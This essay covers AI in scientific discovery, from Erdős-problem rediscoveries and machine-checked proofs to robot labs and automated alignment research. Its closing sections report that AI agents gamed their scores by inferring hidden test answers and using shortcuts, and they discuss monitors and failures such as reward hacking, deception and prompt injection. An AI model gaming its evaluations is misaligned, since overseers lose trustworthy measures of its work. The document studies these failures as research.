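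ClaimNov breaks a proposal into two or three claims and searches for each one separately, because most good papers combine new contributions with old ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding one known contribution to each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov still accepted 91, CoI-Agent 76 and the AI Scientist's check 18. ClaimNov's small lead over CoI-Agent may not appear in other tests, because Liu and colleagues designed both ClaimNov and this test, and the same language model wrote and judged the proposals. The large differences between the other checks are more convincing.

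If the novelty check in an automated research system passes an old idea, the system wastes computing time, but someone may eventually notice the mistake. Rejecting a new idea does damage that is harder to see, because the paper that would have come out of it is never written.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, scattered over many papers and letters. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

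In autumn 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for existing solutions to Erdős problems. Their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which it located published solutions that the website lacked, and ten more on which it found partial progress. In October, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found references that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts.

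Olson (2025) wrote in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair, because in the first case GPT-5 only told Sawhney that there was a reference. A person made the false claim of novelty. The search was useful, since Sawhney and Sellke say that mathematicians had wasted a good deal of effort on problems that others had already solved.

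Two months later, on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price, another young enthusiast, had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed that no human had solved the problem. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By 4 January the two had a proof of Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

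Larger projects had the same difficulty. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used Gemini to go through 700 problems marked open. It settled 13 of them. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine that were already in the literature, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives five and eight. On either count, most of the 13 had been solved before. *From Solvers to Research* also counts the entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to the end of June. In about 60 entries, AI had worked largely alone and nobody had found comparable earlier work. In about 25 others, someone later found comparable work.

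These figures are more informative than a list of successes because they include the old results. Another DeepMind team also reported its failures. In May its best agent solved 9 of the 353 problems it tried, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

An obscure problem can stay marked "open" for years because no one has looked for an existing answer, so solving one is weak evidence of novelty until experts have searched the literature. Rediscovery is less likely with a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which most mathematicians had believed. Nine leading mathematicians contributed to a companion paper on the proof and its importance.

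### New theorems in autumn 2026

Two results from later that year leave even less room for doubt. One concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition requires at least one of three simple statements to be true, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Better methods had reduced the exponent to a smaller multiple of n, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could reduce it below some fixed positive multiple of n.

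On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The o(n) in the title means that the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows, which the hypothesis ruled out. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

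The models very likely had not found an old solution. Many published results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis was true. A published refutation would have undermined all of them, so it could hardly have gone unnoticed the way Erdős's 1977 paper did.

The other result is a counterexample for the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector. A subspace is invariant if the operator never takes a vector out of it. When a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is invariant. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

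The answer is no. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

The models learned from earlier mathematics, as human mathematicians do, and worked on problems people had posed long before, but nobody had known either answer. So the old complaint that machines only rediscover what people already know is no longer true where a proof can settle the matter.

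### New ideas without proofs

In mathematics, people can check separately whether a result is true and whether it is new. Barreto's proof of Problem 333 was a rediscovery but could still be correct. In most other fields the two questions are harder to separate. If nobody has published a hypothesis about a drug, it may be new, or several laboratories may have tried the drug, found that it didn't work and never reported the result. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among the co-scientist's limitations. A better literature search can't solve this, because the failed experiments are not in the literature.

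Google DeepMind says that agents tuned for caution tend to drift towards what people already know, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to go wrong. In mathematics a proof checker would reject the wrong ideas, but in biology they may pass for new findings until someone does the experiment. The same could happen in alignment research if an agent proposed a new way to train models to be honest. Experts could search for earlier versions of the method, but even if they found none, they would not know whether it worked.

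For these fields, Penadés's approach of asking the system about a result that a laboratory has confirmed but not yet published is still one of the best available. It would be much more convincing with fifty such questions from different laboratories, a complete list of the system's inputs, and a count of its wrong answers.

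## Testing what a program proposes

Google's co-scientist took two days to propose its hypothesis about bacterial gene transfer, but the experiments that confirmed it were part of years of laboratory work. Now that language models can generate hypotheses with little effort, the value of generating more depends mostly on how much time and money a test takes and how often it gives the wrong answer.

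### A thousand hypotheses and one test

In a hypothetical case, a program proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. A laboratory checks them all with a test that passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. The test passes 40 true hypotheses and about 48 of the 950 false ones. More than half of the apparent discoveries are therefore wrong, even though the test rejects 95% of false hypotheses.

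The table varies the share of true hypotheses and the number of tests the laboratory can afford.

| Situation | True hypotheses tested | True ones passed | False ones passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tested, 50 true | 50 | 40 | about 48 |
| All 1,000 tested, only 10 true | 10 | 8 | about 50 |
| 100 tested, picked at random from the original 1,000 | about 5 | 4 | about 5 |
| 100 tested, picked by a ranking that puts 20 true ones among them | 20 | 16 | 4 |

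When the share of true hypotheses falls to 1%, only about one in seven of those that pass the test is true. So a program that gives a laboratory many weaker hypotheses makes each positive result less likely to be true, even though the test hasn't changed.

With only 100 tests, the laboratory finds four of the true hypotheses and leaves about 45 untested. If the program generated 10,000 hypotheses of the same quality, the laboratory would still find about four. Ranking the hypotheses better would help much more than generating more of them.

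The laboratory could also repeat the test on the 88 hypotheses that passed. If the test's mistakes are random, 32 true hypotheses and only two or three false ones will pass again. But if the test has a fault that lets through a particular kind of false hypothesis, those hypotheses will pass every time.

### The Robbins proof

In mathematics, a proof checker almost never accepts anything false. It confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A program that proposes proofs can therefore be useful even if it makes a million bad attempts for every good one, because the checker will reject the bad ones.

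An early success of this kind concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington published three equations that define it. Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference in x + y, which can be read as "x or y". The third uses n(x), or "not x":

`n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x`

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace it:

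`n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x`

This equation is true in ordinary logic. "Neither x nor y, or else neither x nor not-y" amounts to "not x", and negating that gives x. The hard part was proving the converse, that every system that obeys the Robbins equation and the two rules about order and grouping (a Robbins algebra) must be Boolean. Huntington and Robbins could not prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski later gave the problem to his students.

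The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation* says it is easy to show that every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean. A program that judged conjectures by trying small examples, as AM did, would therefore have found only confirming cases and could not have settled whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean.

*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how the solution came in two stages. Starting in 1979, a student, S. Winker, looked for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. With hints from theorem-proving programs, he proved by hand that a very weak condition is enough, namely that the algebra contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). The second stage was to show that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair.

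EQP, a theorem prover that McCune's group built at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for a proof by contradiction. It assumed that n(x + y) never equals n(x), combined this assumption with the Robbins equation, and kept deriving new equations until two conflicted. It found the proof on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on one processor.

EQP's search depended on heuristics. To derive a new equation, it had to match two expressions by substituting for their variables. Because the order and grouping of terms don't matter, there can be a huge number of ways to do this. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which is possible in 1,044,569 ways. One of EQP's heuristics cut these to 139. This could in principle have removed a step the proof needed, but it could not have made a false proof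 look correct.

McCune wrote that "proofs found by programs are always questionable", so he did not rely on EQP alone. He had a prover write out every step in detail and a very simple separate program check them. Unlike the prover, the checker was short enough for people to inspect. EQP could not write out its steps in the required form, so McCune used its proof to guide an older prover, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter's proof passed the check. He had Winker's hand-made proofs checked in the same way.

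Hurd calls this the first time a computer had found a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. People still chose the problem and reduced it to a form that suited the program, as they had for BACON, but because the proof could be checked, nobody had to argue about whether the result was right.

### What Lean certifies

Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, also separates finding a proof from checking it. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks the proof. Because of this check, even a complicated or unreliable program can help produce the proof. If a step fails, the AI system receives the error message and can try again without taking up anyone's time. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis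 came with a Lean proof, so other researchers had good reason to believe it before they had worked through the argument.

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which may not be the statement people had in mind. For example, AM's version of Goldbach's conjecture apparently set no limit on the number of primes in the sum, which makes it trivial to prove. If someone typed in that version by mistake, Lean would still accept a proof of it.

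Subtler mistakes come from definitions. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who knows them, but a formula copied from a textbook may mean something slightly different in Lean. A proof can also rest on an assumption that someone added without proving it, although Lean will list these on request. So a mathematician still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the work grows when a theorem needs many new definitions.

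Lean also accepts proofs that nobody understands. This may not matter to a user who needs only the answer, but mathematicians often value a proof for ideas they can use elsewhere, and those ideas may be hard to find in a long machine-written proof. People can sometimes make such a proof easier to understand later. For example, McCune's journal article on the Robbins problem had simpler proofs than the ones he first posted.

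### Adam and the yeast genes

In biology a test is usually an experiment, which can go wrong in ways that a proof checker cannot. Adam, which Kramer and colleagues call the world's first robot scientist, proposed hypotheses about yeast and tested them in its own automated laboratory. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes how Adam looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes. Biochemists think yeast has these enzymes because the reactions they drive seem to occur, but the genes are unknown.

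Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, to propose genes that might encode each enzyme. To test a proposal, it grew yeast without that gene alongside normal yeast, then added chemicals related to the enzyme's reaction and checked whether they affected the two strains differently. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. People supplied materials and removed waste, and ideally someone stayed nearby in case something broke.

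It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 18 passed at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by chance.

The researchers then searched the literature on all 20 genes. Six of the hypotheses already had strong evidence, and Adam had treated the enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. Because these six hypotheses were very probably true, they could be used to check how well the test worked. Five of them had passed, which is close to the 80% in the invented example, though six cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

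The literature search also revealed a possible error. Adam had linked a gene called BCY1 to the enzyme glutaminase, and the growth differences were among the clearest in the study, with a probability below 1 in 10,000 of arising by chance. But biologists already knew that BCY1 helps control a different enzyme, which could explain the differences. Adam's statistical tests could rule out chance but not this other explanation, and more growth curves would have made the result look more certain without showing its cause.

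Twelve of the hypotheses that passed had no earlier evidence for or against them. For a more direct test, King and colleagues chose an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Which genes encode this enzyme had been a puzzle for about 50 years, and Adam had proposed three. The researchers purified the protein that each gene encodes and measured its activity in a test tube, and all three proteins did what Adam had predicted. One of the three genes was among the six rediscoveries, so these hand-run tests directly confirmed two of the twelve new findings, while the other ten were supported only by growth curves.

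Adam got good results in large part because it proposed only a few hypotheses. Its model of metabolism let it choose ones that were each quite likely to be true, so false positives could not outnumber the true ones. But relying on the model meant that Adam could find only genes for reactions already in it, and its builders described the knowledge it produced as modest.

### The A-Lab's new materials

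In November 2023 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. The corrected version of the paper is Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The original title had "novel" in place of "inorganic".

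The laboratory works in a loop:

1. It receives a target compound that calculations predict to be stable. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted crystals.
2. Models trained on published recipes suggest up to five combinations of ingredients and a temperature.
3. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays.
4. Software works out from the X-ray pattern which compounds are present and in what proportions.
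5. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, another program uses the reactions seen so far to suggest a better recipe.

Only 30% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried produced their targets. But the last program found better recipes for nine targets, six of which had not formed at all in the first attempts.

The dispute was about the fourth step. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. To identify a compound, chemists adjust a model of its structure until the calculated peaks match the measured ones, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab automated this procedure. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told Chemistry World (2024) that its refinement was at the level of a complete novice.

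Palgrave and his colleagues set out their objections in full in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined the 36 compounds that made up more than half of their samples, including two that had needed human help, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
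|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, with no evidence of order | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common error is mistaking a known disordered compound for a new ordered one. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two kinds of atom share the same set of positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because a calculation can't easily handle a position that is, for example, part magnesium and part nickel. The database can therefore predict an ordered form of a compound that chemists have long known in a disordered form, which makes the compound look new.

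One of the A-Lab's targets was an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. If these atoms were ordered, the X-ray pattern should have had an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the peak was missing. Leeman and colleagues then compared the width of the crystal's repeating unit with that of two ordinary oxides. The unit is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The structure file for the A-Lab's sample listed 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. A random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel should have that width, and chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

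Five other compounds turned out to be related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had described the compounds' disordered forms in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that anyone claiming a new material must first try to explain the evidence with known ones. The A-Lab had looked for its target in each diffraction pattern, which is a weaker test because a mixture of known compounds can produce similar peaks. Their own fits were also limited, because they lacked the original measurements and had to reconstruct them from published graphs. They did not claim that the fits were definitive.

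### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World reported that he also agreed a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without a person. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim of discovery, which depends on what the lab actually made.

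A formal correction followed in January 2026. In the *Author Correction*, the group said that its materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". It also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and re-examined the X-ray patterns of the remaining 40 reported successes by hand. It confirmed 36 of them and judged four inconclusive, and outside reviewers checked this work. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues counted, since the two groups used different criteria.)

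In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the argument about novelty. The two sides disagree less about whether the A-Lab made its targets than their success counts imply, because Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces a partly disordered version of the target. The corrected paper therefore still lists the magnesium–nickel oxide as a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a well-known mixture. The new fits are better evidence than the automatic ones, but they still rely on X-ray patterns alone, and many chemical societies also expect a measurement of a new material's composition.

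Adam and the A-Lab both treated what was missing from a database as unknown to science. The A-Lab's errors were also related, because a database without disordered structures will repeatedly produce the same kind of false discovery. Another 17 days of work would probably have added more of them. Other systems have the same problem. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) cites a tantalum–chromium oxide that Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted as a new ordered compound, but that turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

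*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that the Berkeley group has since published a new method of X-ray analysis that flags ambiguous results for a human expert. This should make the laboratory more reliable, but the number of materials it can identify will depend partly on how many X-ray patterns the expert has time to read.

### A growing backlog

Scientists who use AI now report a similar problem in many fields. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. They also reported a substantial need to check what AI produced.

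These are scientists' own impressions, and most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. The answers also don't show whether the untested hypotheses are any good, so having more of them may not help. Still, the result is what one would expect if AI speeds up thinking and writing more than experiments. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is not helping as much in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at" still hold back discovery.

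Drug research is an extreme case, because AI can propose many new molecules but each still needs clinical trials. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says scientists are unlikely to pay to test an AI-generated hypothesis unless they have a good reason to expect a result, which makes it more important to rank hypotheses well. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that a program should choose which ideas to pursue by how plausible they are, how much they would cost to examine, and how much the answer would reduce uncertainty. The last criterion can favour an unlikely hypothesis over a likely one if the unlikely one would change more of what people believe. In the co-scientist's biomedical work, experts still made the final choice of what to test in the laboratory.

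Checking also takes time outside the laboratory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The study doesn't count the checking that scientists did without the model.

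### STOC 2027

Even a field with proof checkers can run short of people to judge its results. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 entries. The previous two editions each received about 800 submissions.

The conference had already adopted experimental rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a bad paper can do some harm to its authors' reputations. Every paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

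The video tests whether at least one author can explain the result, which Lean can't check. The test takes little effort and is probably weak, since an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI system. Reviewers would learn more by asking questions, but they have less time to do so with twice as many papers. The limit of five papers is also generous for most researchers, so it mainly stops a few people from submitting dozens.

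The submission figures don't show how many of the papers relied on AI or how many are correct. If every paper came with a Lean proof, the reviewers could spend less time looking for errors, but they would still have to compare 1,665 papers for importance, and there is no equivalent of Lean's proof checker for that.

### Slow, unreliable and missing tests

More computing power helps most when the test is an accurate but slow computation. A laboratory with twice as many processors can check twice as many proofs, or train and measure twice as many small AI models. When the test is a physical experiment, adding robots has the same effect, and computing power helps only indirectly, for instance by improving the ranking. In the invented example, a laboratory that ran 200 tests instead of 100 would find about eight true hypotheses instead of four.

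A test with random errors belongs in the same group, because repeating it makes it more accurate at the price of making it slower.

Repeating a test won't remove false hypotheses that pass because of something they have in common. Testing ten times as many hypotheses wouldn't help the laboratory in the example either, since it would pass 400 true ones and 475 false ones, the same proportion as before. A program that learns from its test results may even produce more of these errors, as AlphaEvolve did when it exploited faulty evaluators. Someone has to work out what the test gets wrong, as Leeman and colleagues did with disorder, and then change the test.

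Sometimes researchers can't answer a question with the available test. One of the A-Lab's compounds contains tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost equally, so its ordered and disordered forms give nearly identical patterns, and more scans would not tell them apart. Chemists can use other instruments to do so, but for some questions about whether an AI system is safe, nobody has yet developed a test that could answer them.

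## AI agents on alignment problems with a numerical score

Some tasks in alignment research are outcome-gradable, which means that a program can quickly score the result. In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic ran two experiments in which teams of AI agents worked on such tasks, and both times the agents scored higher than human researchers.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experimental research of this kind from conceptual research, such as working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, and from making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. The results from 2026 support that view, but they depended heavily on how people had set up the score.

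### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that understand a task better than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem with two language models. The weaker model labels examples, many of them wrongly, and the stronger model learns from those labels. If the stronger model copies the mistakes, it ends up no better than the weaker one. Researchers hope the labels will instead bring out knowledge the stronger model already has.

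Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and a student with four billion. In the main task, the models saw two replies to a chat message and had to predict which one people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

`PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)`

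Here "student" and "teacher" are the two models' test scores, and the ceiling is the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was most confident about. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23, which would be 64.6% accuracy in the invented case.

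Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days. Each could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own workspace, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. After 800 agent-hours they reached a PGR of 0.97, or 79.4% in the invented case. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents. The two researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. We don't know how far the researchers would have got with another 700 hours, so the result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher. But $18,000 would not pay for many months of a researcher's time, so the agents could be useful even if they achieved much less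 per hour.

### From small models to a production model

One of the agents' methods shows how they made progress and also why the progress didn't always carry over. It works roughly like this:

1. Before any training, the student judges each pair of replies several times, with different wordings and with the replies in both orders. This gives a starting estimate of which reply is better.
2. A statistical model estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of pairs.
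3. Bayes' rule combines the student's estimate with the teacher's label.
4. The student trains on the combined labels. Its new judgements then replace the old ones, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student's starting estimate is a 70% chance that reply A is better. The teacher, which is right on 60% of such pairs, chooses B. The combined probability for A is 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the method picks A despite the teacher's choice. If the teacher were right on 90% of such pairs, the probability for A would fall to about 21%, and the method would pick B.

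This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Wen and colleagues then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think the problem was in the first step, because the model's initial preferences between the production replies were too weak. In the invented case, a starting estimate of 50% instead of 70% gives a combined probability of 40% for A. This is the same as the teacher's own estimate, so the method can't correct it. They had tried only one simple way of getting the model to state its preference, and a better one might have helped.

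Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the paper lists that method at 0.78, well below another at 0.93 and the best result of 0.97. The trial is good evidence that success on small models doesn't guarantee success in production, but much weaker evidence about whether the agents' other methods would have worked.

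Tests on other tasks were more encouraging. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had developed on chat data to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. They could adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove components. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still scored twice as high as the best method the researchers had tuned. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's judgements from before training, which were much weaker for code, so it seems to have failed for nearly the same reason as the production trial.

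### Nine copies of the same model

In the run that reached 0.97, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each training example. Another team of nine agents had no assigned directions and soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though Anthropic reports that it was still almost three times the researchers' score.

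To measure the loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices:

`H = −Σ p log₂ p`

For each family, p is the share of agents working on it at that moment. H is 0 if every agent works on the same family, 2 if they are spread evenly over four families, and 3 if they are spread evenly over eight. H stayed higher when agents were assigned directions than when they weren't, in which case it fell quickly, a drop the researchers call "entropy collapse".

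They had also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Self-training dominated this pool too, and extra rounds of checking and debate reduced the problem but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents that committed to them wasted computing time.

The agents' ideas probably lost variety because nine copies of one model share the same training and tend to choose the same ideas. All nine can propose the same idea, a repetition that DENDRAL's generator avoided by listing each structure exactly once. Giving each agent a sentence or so of human guidance made a large difference here, so the people who wrote those directions deserve some of the credit for the 0.97.

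### Scores without supervision

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to check whether it worked. Others trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test answers from how the score changed with their submissions.

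Working out the hidden answers corrupted the score, much as H59 did when it added its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Choosing the most common answer is more like EURISKO's use of the Traveller loopholes, because it was a real way to do well on the test but didn't help with the underlying problem. People supervising a very capable AI system can't assume that its most common answer is right.

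Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent such hacks. For example, in the coding task they made correct and incorrect solutions equally common at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not reveal which were correct. They still failed to predict any of the hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected the hacks and disqualified those entries.

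As a remedy, they recommend testing the agents' methods on datasets not used in the search. Harder problems of the same type aren't enough. The shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder test problems, presumably because the same patterns occur there.

This also affects how much weight the 0.97 deserves. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents could submit predictions for the chat test as often as they liked, so the test gradually became practice material. The score on new chat data would probably be lower. The results on mathematics and coding are more convincing, because the agents developed the methods tested there on a different task.

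### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner instead studied ten faults that models already have. For each fault, they chose a small open model with plenty of room for improvement. Teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to train the fault out of the model.

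| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States, under pressure, something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
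| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

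The last column combines three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method. For each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is calculated like PGR, but with the untrained model's score in place of the teacher's and a perfect score as the ceiling. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed 0.3 of a possible 0.6, or half the gap.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of their product. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so agents can't do well by ignoring the hardest one.

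Each run went as follows:

1. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote up the methods they found, in enough detail for others to reproduce them.
2. Five research agents read this survey and the results so far. Each picked a method and wrote a short paper on how it worked and why it should help. The paper was final before training began, so an agent could not invent a new explanation to suit the result.
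3. A monitor, also a Claude model, compared the code with the paper. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The approved code trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one high-end processor.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, and teams typically tried 150 to 200 methods. The agents improved the score for all ten failures, though by very different amounts. The smallest improvement was on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with people too readily.

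### Did the models really improve?

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method improved on the untrained model on every hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when they applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, while a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. Of the three tests, Petri probably provides the best evidence for the reported methods, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading ones.

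Having several benchmarks was important because an agent that improves its score on only one may find a method that works mostly on that benchmark. One team that worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. Teams that worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark had much the same problem.

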